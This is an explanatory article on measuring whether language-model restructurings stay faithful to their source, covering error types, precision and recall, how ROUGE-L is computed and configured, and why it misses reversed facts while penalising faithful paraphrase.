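# Measuring whether text restructured by a language model stays faithful to its source: ROUGE-L and human rubrics

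## What a faithful rewrite must keep

In restructuring, a language model reorganises a text, usually under headings, without aiming to shorten it or change its meaning. The original text is the source, and the model's output is the rewrite, which is faithful to the extent that it agrees with the source. Language models can write fluently even when they depart from the source, so fluency is not evidence of faithfulness, and anyone who relies on rewrites needs a way to check them. One common check is ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest list of words that the two texts share in the same order. Another is a rubric, a set of written instructions that people or other language models use to compare the two texts and score the rewrite on points such as completeness. Both checks require someone to decide first what counts as an error.

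### What restructuring asks for

A restructured text, unlike a summary, should keep all of the source's content. If the source is ten pages of minutes, every decision, figure and caveat should still be in the output, though perhaps in a different place.

*Dr Genré* (Li, Nham and colleagues, 2025) sorts free rewriting by aim: a fact-correcting rewrite is supposed to change the content, a stylistic one must add no new information, and a conversational one follows the user's request, such as making a dry email more enthusiastic. Restructuring belongs with the stylistic kind. *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) found that models told to improve an argument shortened the text and merged sentences, while persuasiveness and coherence increased. That trade-off is reasonable for an opinion piece but would be a bad one for a dosing guideline.

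Some rewrites serve as input to another model. In *Enhancing LLM's Cognition via Structurization*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reorganise long passages into a topic, its main aspects and the details under each, so that a second model can find information in them more easily. They note that summarising would lose the detail. Other rewrites become training data. *RePro* (2025) describes a rephraser for web pages, trained with rewards for keeping the meaning, structure and length of the original.

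Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, used a model to convert 2.1 million free-text reports from the archive of a Munich university hospital into filled-in templates, with no human in the loop.

Plain-language versions are a third use. Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, built a GPT-4 pipeline to make the British health service's guide to injectable medicines easier to read while preserving its critical content. The ban on new content is harder to apply to this kind of rewrite. In *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports*, radiologists scored whether the lay version offered helpful information that the original lacked, and this counted as a merit. An explanation of "atelectasis", for example, helps a patient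 but is strictly an addition. Evaluators must decide beforehand whether to allow such additions.

English Wikipedia lets editors use models for basic copyedits to their own writing, provided the model adds no content of its own. According to the rule, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), models "can go beyond what you ask of them" and change the meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays from 2021 and found that even prompts for grammar fixes alone produced changes in meaning. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed one student's conclusion that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so that the essay said the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

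### Faithful is not the same as true

For this task, a rewrite should keep what the source contains, including its errors. If a source dates the Battle of Hastings to 1067, the rewrite should too, because correcting the year to 1066 would make it accurate but unfaithful.

A true statement in a rewrite is still unfaithful if the source does not support it, and this kind of error is easy to overlook. *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy, 2026) describes a podcast script that Google's NotebookLM generated from a well-known 2017 machine-learning paper. The script mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. The remark is accurate, but nothing in the paper supports it, since ChatGPT did not exist in 2017.

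Models do make silent corrections, and Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents from templates that presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. In each pair, one document's claim agreed with what models treat as true and the other's conflicted with it. Models summarised each document, and a judge model labelled each summary as faithful or not. When prompted directly, every aligned model had a higher faithfulness rate on the agreeable documents than on the conflicting ones, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, and summarised only two thirds of the conflicting documents faithfully. The most harmful response was what Zahraei and colleagues call silent inversion, where the summary states the opposite of the source without signalling the change. One version of the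 open model Tulu-3 did this on 47% of the safety-related documents.

Those rates come from documents built to provoke a conflict, and from summaries, so they don't show how often a restructured set of minutes will contain a "correction". They do matter for how to instruct a judge, because an annotator who checks the rewrite against general knowledge will reward this failure. To avoid this, Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, instructs the judge models not to fact-check the source and to judge only the relationship between the two texts. A rewriting model can still flag a mistake it finds. Zahraei and colleagues count a summary as faithful if it reports the claim intact and puts a disclaimer separately.

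### Four kinds of error

Take a one-sentence source: "The board rejected the merger by 7 votes to 4 and will review the pension plan in June."

| Error | Definition | Example in a rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Source content is missing | "The board rejected the merger by 7 votes to 4." |
| Addition | The source does not support the content | "After a long debate, the board rejected the merger by 7 votes to 4 and will review the pension plan in June." |
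| Distortion | Source content is present but its meaning has changed | "The board approved the merger by 7 votes to 4 and will review the pension plan in June." |
| Misfiling | A correct statement stands under the wrong heading | Under "Completed work": "Pension plan review, June." |

Additions and distortions together make up hallucination.

Distortions can be much smaller than a reversed vote. One of Kaliutau's cases changes "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent", which would be false if the true value were 1.49 percent, though the original would still hold. Kaliutau's test is to look for a situation that the source allows but the rewrite rules out, so nobody needs to know the real value. This catches claims that have become stronger. The reverse test, looking for a situation that the rewrite allows but the source rules out, catches weakened claims, such as "will" changed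 to "may".

Omission and distortion can be hard to tell apart. In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) discuss a licence that allows people to add cover texts to a list "in the Modified Version". The simplified sentence omits those four words and so extends the permission to the unmodified version, which the licence implicitly forbids. Devaraj and colleagues label this a deletion. Annotators could equally call it a distortion, but using the same label matters more than which one they choose.

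Misfiling can happen only in restructuring, because it requires new headings. *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (Hartsock, Lam and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating it, because the system sorted the existing sentences of CT reports under anatomical headings without rewriting them. Two radiologists reviewed 45 of the reports and agreed that none had lost clinically important information or gained invented content. They agreed that 2 had at least one sentence in the wrong section and disagreed about another 12, mostly over borderline placements and matters of preference. The harder problem may therefore be getting two competent people to agree that a sentence is misfiled. For example, "No free intraperitoneal air" could reasonably go under the bowel or the peritoneum. Misfiling does real damage when the heading makes a claim, as "Completed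 work" does.

Omission seems to be the most common of the four in the Munich archive. A radiologist there classified the main error in the 100 reports whose output differed most from a corrected version. Incomplete transcription accounted for 63, wrong or misplaced transcription for 29 and hallucination for 4. Puttkammer and colleagues regard omission as easier to manage than hallucination, because a gap shows up as an empty field or as the placeholder "not mentioned", whereas invented content looks like any other content. But if the radiologist did mention the finding and the model missed it, the placeholder is a false statement about the source. Only a comparison with the source can show whether that has happened.

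Older work on summarisation divides the errors differently. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the source, and extrinsic if it adds material the source does not contain. These categories roughly match distortions and additions, but there are exceptions. One system in their study turned the politician Zac Goldsmith into "Nigel Goldsmith". They class "Nigel" as extrinsic because the name appears nowhere in the article, but in the terms used here it is a distortion, because the source named the man and the rewrite got his name wrong. The scheme does not cover omissions, because annotators looked only for unsupported words in the summary. Maynez and colleagues were also willing to accept hallucinations that were true and improved the summary, but these should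 not be accepted in restructured text.

### Precision, recall and F1

An evaluator can measure errors by splitting both texts into single statements and counting how many the other text supports. Precision is the share of the rewrite's statements that the source supports, and recall is the share of the source's statements that the rewrite keeps.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{supported statements in the rewrite}}{\text{all statements in the rewrite}}$$

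$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{source statements preserved in the rewrite}}{\text{all statements in the source}}$$

If a source has 20 statements and its rewrite keeps 16 intact, distorts one, omits three and adds one, the rewrite has 18 statements. Its precision is 16/18, or 0.89, and its recall is 16/20, or 0.80. An addition lowers precision and an omission lowers recall, an interpretation Devaraj and colleagues share. A distortion lowers both, because the rewrite gains an unsupported statement and fails to preserve one from the source. Putting a statement under the wrong heading lowers neither, unless the heading counts as part of the statement.

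F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the example, F1 is 0.84. F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A rewrite that copied only one of the 20 statements would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05, which gives an ordinary average of 0.53 but an F1 of 0.10. F1 doesn't show whether precision or recall was low, so it is worth reporting both alongside it. The same formulas work for units other than statements, and ROUGE-L applies them to words.

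### Comparing with a reference or with the source

Most older metrics for generated text, including ROUGE, are reference-based, meaning they measure how close the output is to a reference answer written by a person. A source-based evaluation instead compares the rewrite directly with its source.

Flaws in a reference make any score based on it less reliable. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, including the summaries the journalists had written. Of the journalists' summaries, 76.9% contained something the article did not support, mainly because each was the article's original opening sentence and included facts that the rest did not repeat. A system that imitates such references well will learn to add unsupported information. Devaraj and colleagues found the opposite problem in a standard set of news stories that professionals had rewritten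 in simpler language. In 84% of the sentence pairs there was a nontrivial deletion, and about half of those deletions removed the main idea.

Comparing a restructured text with a reference is also difficult because one text can have many good arrangements and a reference shows only one. Comparing it with the source is therefore the natural choice. However, an untouched copy of the source is perfectly faithful, so checking whether any restructuring took place requires a separate score.

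### Correlation as a test of a metric

The usual way to find out whether an automatic metric is any good is to collect a set of outputs, have people score them, run the metric on the same outputs and see whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. Spearman's coefficient does this with ranks. With $n$ outputs, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of output $i$,

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

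The coefficient is 1 when the two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If people rank five rewrites 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the metric ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, the squared differences add up to 4 and the coefficient is 0.8.

In a study of news summaries, Maynez and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.16 between ROUGE-L and human judgements of faithfulness. A classifier that estimated whether the article logically implied the summary reached 0.43. Both figures come from very short summaries with flawed references, so applying them to restructured text would require new evidence. A correlation of 0.16 is so weak that a metric's ranking is almost no help in predicting the human one.

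A high coefficient also needs careful interpretation, because it depends on which outputs are in the set and what the human raters were doing. A metric that easily separates terrible rewrites from decent ones may be useless for comparing the decent ones. *Multidisciplinary attitudes towards LLM-structured oncologic CT reports* warns that high reader ratings for completeness and precision are no evidence that a conversion is free of omissions or altered measurements, so a metric that tracks such ratings may be tracking how complete a report looks. Correlation also describes a whole set of rewrites, but someone checking one set of minutes needs to know whether this rewrite has turned a rejection into an approval. The number of planted or known errors the metric catches is more useful for that purpose.

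## How to compute ROUGE-L between a source and its rewrite

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in *ROUGE: A Package for Automatic Evaluation of Summaries* (2004). The package scored machine-written summaries by the words and phrases they shared with summaries written by people. At first it reported only recall. According to Lin's *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package* (2005), recall was enough because the evaluation series of the time, the Document Understanding Conference, limited the length of summaries, so no system could raise its score by writing more. Lin later added precision and F-measure for outputs without a length limit.

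To score a restructured text, an evaluator can use the source as the reference in place of a human summary. Recall is then the share of the source's words that appear in the rewrite in the same order, and precision is the share of the rewrite's words that match the source in order. Low recall is more informative for a restructured text than for a summary, because a restructured text should be about as long as its source. A 100-word summary of a 400-word article can't have a recall above 0.25, however good it is.

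### The longest common subsequence

ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the source and its rewrite. A subsequence is what remains of a text after deleting words without reordering the rest.

Checking every subsequence would take too long, because a text of $m$ words has $2^m$ of them. Dynamic programming avoids this by solving the problem for short openings of the two texts and building up. Call the source's words $x_1 \dots x_m$ and the rewrite's words $y_1 \dots y_n$, and let $L(i,j)$ be the LCS length for the first $i$ words of the source and the first $j$ words of the rewrite. Then

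$$L(i,j) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i = 0 \text{ or } j = 0 \\ L(i-1,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{if } x_i = y_j \\ \max\{L(i-1,\,j),\; L(i,\,j-1)\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the two current words match, they add one to the LCS length for the words before them. If they differ, the LCS can't end with both, so its length is the larger of the two lengths found by leaving out one word or the other. The LCS length for the whole texts is $L(m,n)$.

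Take the source "They adopt ROUGE" and the rewrite "ROUGE is adopted", a pair that Liu and colleagues printed to show how ROUGE-L handles a paraphrase. The source runs down the side of the table and the rewrite along the top:

| | (nothing) | ROUGE | is | adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| They | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ROUGE | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom right cell gives an LCS of 1. Both texts have three words, so precision, recall and F1 are each 1/3.

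Part of the problem is that "adopt" and "adopted" count as different words. A stemmer fixes this by stripping endings such as "-ed" and "-ing". With stemming, two of the three words match, so ROUGE-1, which ignores word order, rises from 1/3 to 2/3. The "adopt" row gains a 1 in its last cell, but ROUGE-L stays at 1/3 because "adopt" comes before "ROUGE" in the source and after it in the rewrite, so no common subsequence can contain both.

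### From the LCS to a score

Writing $L$ for the LCS length of the full texts,

$$R = \frac{L}{m} \qquad P = \frac{L}{n} \qquad F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

The weight $\beta$ controls how much recall matters relative to precision. At $\beta = 1$ the formula gives F1, and larger values favour recall. Lin's package instead uses $\alpha = 1/(1+\beta^2)$, with a default of 0.5, which corresponds to F1. Accidentally swapping the source and the rewrite exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, so checking F1 alone won't reveal the mistake.

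ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 count shared single words and shared pairs of adjacent words. For a run of $n$ words $g$ that occurs $c_S(g)$ times in the source and $c_R(g)$ times in the rewrite,

$$\text{ROUGE-}n \text{ recall} = \frac{\sum_g \min\{c_S(g),\, c_R(g)\}}{\sum_g c_S(g)}$$

Precision has the same numerator but divides by the number of such runs in the rewrite.

*Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) calculates ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L for "The weather is cold today" and "It is freezing today". The sentences share "is" and "today", but "cold" and "freezing" don't count as a match, so ROUGE-1 recall is 2/5, or 0.4. ROUGE-2 is zero because they share no adjacent pair of words. The two shared words appear in the same order in both sentences, so the longest common subsequence is 2, which gives ROUGE-L a precision of 2/4, a recall of 2/5 and an F1 of 0.44.

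### ROUGE-Lsum and reordered sentences

Restructuring moves whole sentences, which lowers ROUGE-L even if every word is kept. Suppose the source reads "The board rejected the merger. It will review the pension plan in June." and the rewrite gives the same two sentences in the opposite order. Both texts have 13 words. The longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both is the eight-word sentence about the pension plan, so ROUGE-L is 8/13, or 0.62.

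The summary-level variant, ROUGE-Lsum, takes each source sentence separately, finds its LCS with every sentence of the rewrite, and counts the source words that appear in at least one of those matches. With source sentences $s_1 \dots s_u$ and a rewrite $T$,

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{u} |\text{LCS}_\cup(s_i, T)|}{m} \qquad P_{\text{sum}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{u} |\text{LCS}_\cup(s_i, T)|}{n}$$

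where $\text{LCS}_\cup$ is the union of the matches. The swapped pair now scores 1.

The union also helps when a model splits a sentence. If the source has "The board rejected the merger by 7 votes to 4" and the rewrite has "The board rejected the merger. The vote was 7 to 4.", the rewrite's first sentence matches five source words and its second adds "7", "to" and "4", so recall is 8/10 and precision is 8/11. Word order within a sentence still matters, so "ROUGE is adopted" would score 1/3 on this variant too.

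The result depends on where the software ends each sentence. Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation*, a widely used package, ignores line breaks for rougeL but treats them as sentence boundaries for rougeLsum. If neither text in the swapped example has a line break, each counts as a single sentence and rougeLsum falls back to 0.62. Text copied from a PDF can cause the opposite problem, because a break at the end of every printed line makes each line count as a sentence. The package has an option that splits text into sentences instead, which is sensible to use on both texts. Published scores can also be ambiguous. Google notes that the "ROUGE-L" in *Get To The Point*, a well-known summarisation paper, is the summary-level version.

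### Settings that change the number

Before comparing two texts, the software splits them into words, a step called tokenisation. By default, *ROUGE Score* in TorchMetrics, a library of evaluation metrics, replaces every character that is not a letter or digit with a space. This removes commas and full stops, which is usually what an evaluator wants, but also symbols that carry meaning. "<5 mg" and ">5 mg" become identical, as do "−4" and "4", and "1.5" becomes two words, "1" and "5".

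*Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) warns that Hugging Face's ROUGE implementation can return zero or nearly zero for non-Latin scripts unless the user supplies a tokeniser. The paper used a multilingual language model's tokeniser, which splits text into pieces that can be smaller than words. The resulting scores are usable but not comparable with scores computed on whole words.

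Stemming is off by default in Lin's package and in those of Hugging Face and TorchMetrics, but Google's usage example turns it on. With stemming, ROUGE-L counts "approved" and "approves" as a match. This is useful when the change is a harmless edit, but the same change may turn a past decision into a standing practice, and the score would not show it.

Lin's package can also remove stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of", but it keeps them by default. They should stay when checking faithfulness, because the list of about 600 stop words includes numbers and the names of days and months. Google left the option out of its own package partly for this reason. With those words removed, changing a June deadline to a July deadline might not affect the score.

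Adding headings to a text can lower its ROUGE-L precision and F1 even when the source's wording is unchanged. The templates that Liu and colleagues use for restructured text start with a sentence naming the topic and continue with numbered headings in bold, sometimes with bullets underneath. TorchMetrics' default cleaning removes the asterisks and bullet marks but leaves the numbers and heading words, which count as part of the rewrite. Suppose a model copies a 300-word source word for word and adds a ten-word opening sentence and five numbered headings of four words each. The rewrite has 335 words, counting the five numbers, so recall is 1, precision is 0.90 and F1 is 0.94.

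Removing the headings before scoring solves that problem but can lower recall by deleting source content. This happens if, for example, the model has moved "pension plan" out of a sentence and into a heading, with only "Review in June" below it. Reporting the score with and without headings shows how much they affect it.

The last choice is how to average over a set of texts. Lin's default gives every text equal weight, while another setting pools the words so that long texts count for more. If a 100-word source has a recall of 0.9 and a 900-word source has a recall of 0.5, the first method gives an average recall of 0.70 and the second gives 0.54.

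### Why unrelated texts score above zero

Two long texts on unrelated subjects still share many everyday words. About one word in twenty of ordinary English prose is "the", so two 1,000-word reports would each contain about 50 of them. Those 50 repetitions form a common subsequence, which alone gives a ROUGE-L score of 0.05. Words such as "of", "and" and "to" lengthen the subsequence wherever they fall in the same order in both reports.

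This effect persists in longer texts because the LCS grows with them. In a simplified case, both texts are random sequences of equal length, drawn from $k$ equally common words. As the texts get longer, the LCS divided by the length approaches a fixed value, which is close to $2/\sqrt{k}$ for large $k$. With 100 words, the value is slightly under 0.2. Real vocabularies are far larger, but a few words make up so much of any text that the overlap remains substantial.

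An evaluator can measure this floor by scoring each rewrite against the wrong source, taken from another document in the same set. If mismatched pairs average 0.2, a score of 0.3 is only 0.1 above what unrelated text gets. The floor can be higher for ROUGE-Lsum, since each source sentence can match words by chance in every sentence of the rewrite. For short texts, the floor may be zero, because two unrelated sentences can easily share no words.

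Scores that are all zero are therefore suspicious. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) note in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* that scores of exactly 0 or 1 are unlikely across a large dataset and often indicate an implementation mistake. One such mistake would be using a tokeniser that discards the source's entire alphabet.

### Missing settings and faulty software

In *Rogue Scores* (2023), Max Grusky reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE. Most of the reported scores were impossible to reproduce because papers routinely left out the necessary settings. Many papers also used nonstandard packages with errors that produced provably incorrect scores. Because authors rarely cited their software, Grusky found it nearly impossible to tell which published scores were correct.

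"ROUGE-L" can refer to several formulas. *RoLargeSum* (2024), a paper on a Romanian news dataset, defines it as recall alone. Leite and Soares, in the Google Cloud teaching page *Evaluate Summarization*, set $\beta$ to precision divided by recall, so the weight changes with every pair of texts. The aac-metrics package, which scores descriptions of audio clips, sets $\beta$ to 1.2 by default (*Source code for aac_metrics.functional.rouge_l*). It inherited its code from an older package for image captions, and Grusky traced the value to a mix-up with ROUGE-W, a variant that rewards unbroken runs of matching words. Lin gives 1.2 as a typical setting for ROUGE-W.

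If a 300-word source and its 200-word rewrite have an LCS of 180 words, precision is 0.90 and recall is 0.60.

| Definition of "ROUGE-L" | Where it appears | Score |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Lin's default | 0.72 |
| F with $\beta = 1.2$ | aac-metrics | 0.69 |
| F with $\beta = P/R$ | Leite and Soares | 0.67 |
| Recall | *RoLargeSum* | 0.60 |

All four numbers describe the same two texts, so a difference of 0.12 between two papers could come entirely from the formula.

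Some software doesn't compute the LCS correctly. MMEval, another evaluation library, computes ROUGE-L with a text-matching tool from Python's standard library. The tool finds the longest unbroken run of shared words, then looks for more matches only between the words before that run in both texts and between the words after it. With the source "Prices, wages and rents fell in June" and the rewrite "In June prices, then wages, then rents all fell", it matches "in June" first. Nothing comes after those words in the source or before them in the rewrite, so it stops at two matching words. The true LCS is "prices wages rents fell", which has four.

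Lin's notes for the 2005 release of the original ROUGE package describe an error in earlier 1.5 versions that left the last item out of every average. The effect would be tiny in a set of a thousand texts but not in a set of ten.

Later work suggests that the problems Grusky described persist. *Instructive Dialogue Summarization with Query Aggregations* (2023) found that three ROUGE implementations were in common use for summarising conversations and gave varied results, so it reported scores from a second package alongside its main ones. In mid-2026 Google's package was still at version 0.1.2, the one Grusky had tested, and aac-metrics still had a default beta of 1.2. Different defaults are harmless if everyone knows about them, but a reader who sees only "ROUGE-L: 0.69" cannot tell which default produced the score.

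Anyone who reports ROUGE-L for a rewrite should give the package and its version, say whether stemming was on, and report precision and recall as well as F1. For restructured text, they should also explain how they split sentences and treated headings. When comparing two models, running both sets of rewrites through the same script is safer than comparing a new score with a published one.

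## What paraphrase, reordering and changed facts do to the score

Even with every setting right, ROUGE-L measures how far the wording has moved, which is a poor guide to whether the meaning has moved too. A 13-word source is enough to show it: "The committee approved the plan on Monday. It will cost 40 million dollars." Of the four rewrites below, only A is faithful. When precision and recall count equally, F1 reduces to twice the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS) divided by the total length of the two texts:

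$$F_1 = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

| | Rewrite | Change | Words | LCS | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "At a price of 40 million dollars, the plan was passed by the committee on Monday." | Reworded, nothing lost | 16 | 4 | 8/29 = 0.28 |
| B | "The committee rejected the plan on Monday. It will cost 40 million dollars." | Decision reversed | 13 | 12 | 12/13 = 0.92 |
| C | "The committee approved the plan on Monday." | Cost omitted | 7 | 7 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
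| D | "The committee approved the plan on Monday. It will cost 40 million dollars. Residents welcomed the decision." | Reaction added | 17 | 13 | 26/30 = 0.87 |

The faithful rewrite, A, scores lowest, and the version that reverses the decision scores highest. The longest sequence of words A shares with the source in the same order is only four words, either "the plan on Monday" or "the committee on Monday". A's score is below 0.3, the cut-off that *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) uses when judging answers by ROUGE.

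ROUGE can also score a false answer above a correct paraphrase when the passages are longer. Rudd and colleagues give a reference answer about the Apollo 11 mission and two candidates. One copies the reference's phrasing but puts the landing on Mars, and the other is a correct paraphrase with "moon rocks" for "lunar samples". They point out that ROUGE would score the Mars version higher. On their texts, ROUGE-L is 0.66 for the Mars version and 0.33 for the paraphrase.

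### Why faithful rewrites lose points

Comparing A's ROUGE-L with two related scores shows how much of the loss comes from new words and how much from new order. A scores 18/29, or 0.62, on ROUGE-1, which ignores order, so new words account for a loss of 0.38. It scores 14/29, or 0.48, on ROUGE-Lsum, which matches the source one sentence at a time. This further drop of 0.14 comes from the new order inside the first sentence. The remaining drop of 0.21, to a ROUGE-L of 0.28, comes from putting the cost before the decision.

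The two texts have 11 unmatched words between them. Seven are function words ("at", "a", "of", "was", "by", "it" and "will"), and only "approved", "passed", "cost" and "price" are content words.

Making one kind of change at a time shows what each costs. All of these rewrites are faithful:

| Change | Rewrite | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "The committee passed the plan on Monday. It will cost 40 million dollars." | 0.92 | 0.92 |
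| Moved phrase | "On Monday the committee approved the plan. It will cost 40 million dollars." | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Split sentence | "The committee approved the plan. It did so on Monday. The plan will cost 40 million dollars." | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Change of voice | "The plan was approved by the committee on Monday. It will cost 40 million dollars." | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Headings and note style | "Decision: committee approved plan on Monday. Cost: 40 million dollars." | 0.78 | 0.78 |
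| Merged sentences | "The committee approved the 40 million dollar plan on Monday." | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Replacing one word with a synonym lowers the score least, but "passed" lowers it exactly as much as "rejected" does in B, because ROUGE-L counts each as one word that fails to match. The score falls further when a writer replaces several words. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with the reference "people like foreign cars". ROUGE-L gives the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars" 0.25 and the unrelated sentence "people like visiting places abroad" 0.44.

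Moving "on Monday" to the front removes two words from the LCS. Moving a long paragraph removes either that paragraph or the text it moved past, because the LCS can't include both. A change of voice lowers the score more for its size, because the subject and object swap places around the verb. The best match for the passive sentence is "the approved the on Monday", which omits both the subject and object nouns.

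Merging lowers the score most here. It moves the figure of 40 million into the middle of the first sentence, out of order, so the LCS is just the first sentence's original words. Recall is 7/13, the same as for C, which deleted the cost. Precision is lower than C's because the moved words count as unmatched, so the faithful merger scores 0.61 and the deletion scores 0.70.

Headings lower the ROUGE-L score more when the text under them is turned into notes, because notes drop words such as "the", "it" and "will" that made up a good part of the match. Restructured text typically does this, and its score can fall a lot even when no content is lost.

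### Errors that cost almost nothing

The same arithmetic makes serious errors cheap:

| Error | Source | Rewrite | ROUGE-L for the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "It will cost 40 million dollars." | "It will not cost 40 million dollars." | 0.96 |
| Lost hedge | "It will cost about 40 million dollars." | "It will cost 40 million dollars." | 0.96 |
| Wrong number | "It will cost 40 million dollars." | "It will cost 400 million dollars." | 0.92 |
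| Weakened claim | "It will cost 40 million dollars." | "It may cost 40 million dollars." | 0.92 |

Inserting "not" lowers the score less than replacing a word does, because every source word is still there and recall stays at 1. The faithful rewrites in the previous table all score lower than these errors, except the synonym, which ties with two of them and scores below the rest.

Swapped roles are a partial exception because ROUGE-L is sensitive to word order, which Lin presented as an advantage. Against "police killed the gunman", the sentence "police kill the gunman" gets 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" gets 0.50, while ROUGE-2 gives both the same score. But the faithful passive "the gunman was killed by police" gets only 0.40, less than the sentence with the roles swapped, because word order alone can't distinguish a change of voice from a change in who killed whom.

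Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built a dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs with similar wording, some of which differ in meaning. Their program swapped words or phrases of the same type within a sentence, such as two place names or two adjectives, and used a language model to select results that read naturally. Human raters then corrected the sentences and judged whether each pair meant the same thing. For sentences from Wikipedia, 88% of the swaps changed the meaning. To get enough true paraphrases with similar wording, they also translated sentences into German and back. Compared with the paper's opening example, "Flights from New York to Florida", the paraphrase "Flights to Florida from NYC" gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.55, while "Flights from Florida to New York", which reverses the route, gets 0.67.

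Zhang, Kishore and colleagues used part of this dataset to test several metrics. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. ROUGE-L reached 0.740 on ordinary pairs of questions from the website Quora but fell to 0.536 on the scrambled pairs. The ordinary result is fairly good and probably explains some of the trust people place in the score, since counting shared words works when different meanings usually come with different words. A rewrite of a source is closer to the scrambled case, because nearly all its vocabulary comes from the source whether or not the rewrite is accurate.

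ROUGE is especially poor at detecting errors made from the source's own words. In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) asked people to introduce one error each into summaries of news articles, which produced 889 pairs of original and altered summaries. They scored both against the article with ROUGE-2 precision, which is stricter than ROUGE-L because it requires adjacent words to match. In the larger part of the dataset, where annotators had to produce a given type of error, the altered summary scored lower in 67% of pairs. The rate was 86% when the error introduced a person or thing from outside the article, but only 52% when it changed what happened using information already in the article. One altered summary changed the value of a drug seizure from 105 million dollars to 250 million, and the number 250 appears in the article as the weight of some cocaine in kilograms. A model rewriting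 minutes that contain a dozen figures has many chances to make the same kind of mistake.

The AUC in that test was 53%, so even where the error lowered the score, the drop was too small to be useful without the correct version for comparison. Scores vary far more between articles than between a summary and its altered version, and someone checking a rewrite has no correct version to compare it with.

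### Longer documents hide single errors

If a rewrite copies a source of $n$ words and replaces one of them, its score is

$$\frac{n-1}{n} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

Changing one word lowers the score by 0.08 in the 13-word example, to 0.92. The same change leaves the score at 0.995 for a 200-word source and at 0.9998 for ten pages of minutes with 500 words a page. Papers usually report ROUGE to two or three decimals, so a decision reversed by one word in the ten-page document would not show up. Ten such reversals in a 1,000-word document would still leave the score at 0.99.

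Replacing one word in ten with a synonym keeps the meaning but lowers the ROUGE-L score by about 0.10 at any document length, because the number of replaced words grows with the document. In a 1,000-word text, that is a hundred times the drop caused by the reversed decision. A difference of 0.02 between two models is therefore much more likely to come from their choice of synonyms than from their errors.

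Scoring each sentence separately makes the error visible again, at least in a lightly edited text. "The committee rejected the plan on Monday" scores 6/7, or 0.86, against its source sentence. The accurate paraphrase "The committee passed the plan on Monday" gets the same score, so sentence-level scoring makes changes easier to see but doesn't show which ones matter.

### Repairs that still compare words

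People have known about the paraphrase problem since ROUGE was introduced, and most proposed fixes loosen the rule for what counts as a match.

Stemming, the oldest adjustment, raises the score of "police kill the gunman" from 0.75 to 1. It changes none of the four committee scores, because "approved", "passed" and "rejected" have different stems, as do "cost" and "price".

*ROUGE 2.0* (Ganesan, 2018) goes further by adding a synonym dictionary to ROUGE-1. It was tested on phone reviews where the reference had "display" and the summary had "screen". Recall for one summary rose from 0.46 to 0.54, and from 0.80 to 1 when very common words were excluded. A synonym dictionary helps ROUGE-L much less. If a perfect dictionary matched "passed" with "approved" and "price" with "cost", A's LCS would grow only from four words to five, and its score from 0.28 to 0.34, because the matched words would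 still be in the wrong order.

METEOR, a metric for machine translation, deals with both problems. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, match identical words first, then words with the same stem, then synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. The matches don't have to be in order. With precision $P$ and recall $R$ computed from them,

$$\text{METEOR} = \frac{10PR}{R+9P}\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^3\right)$$

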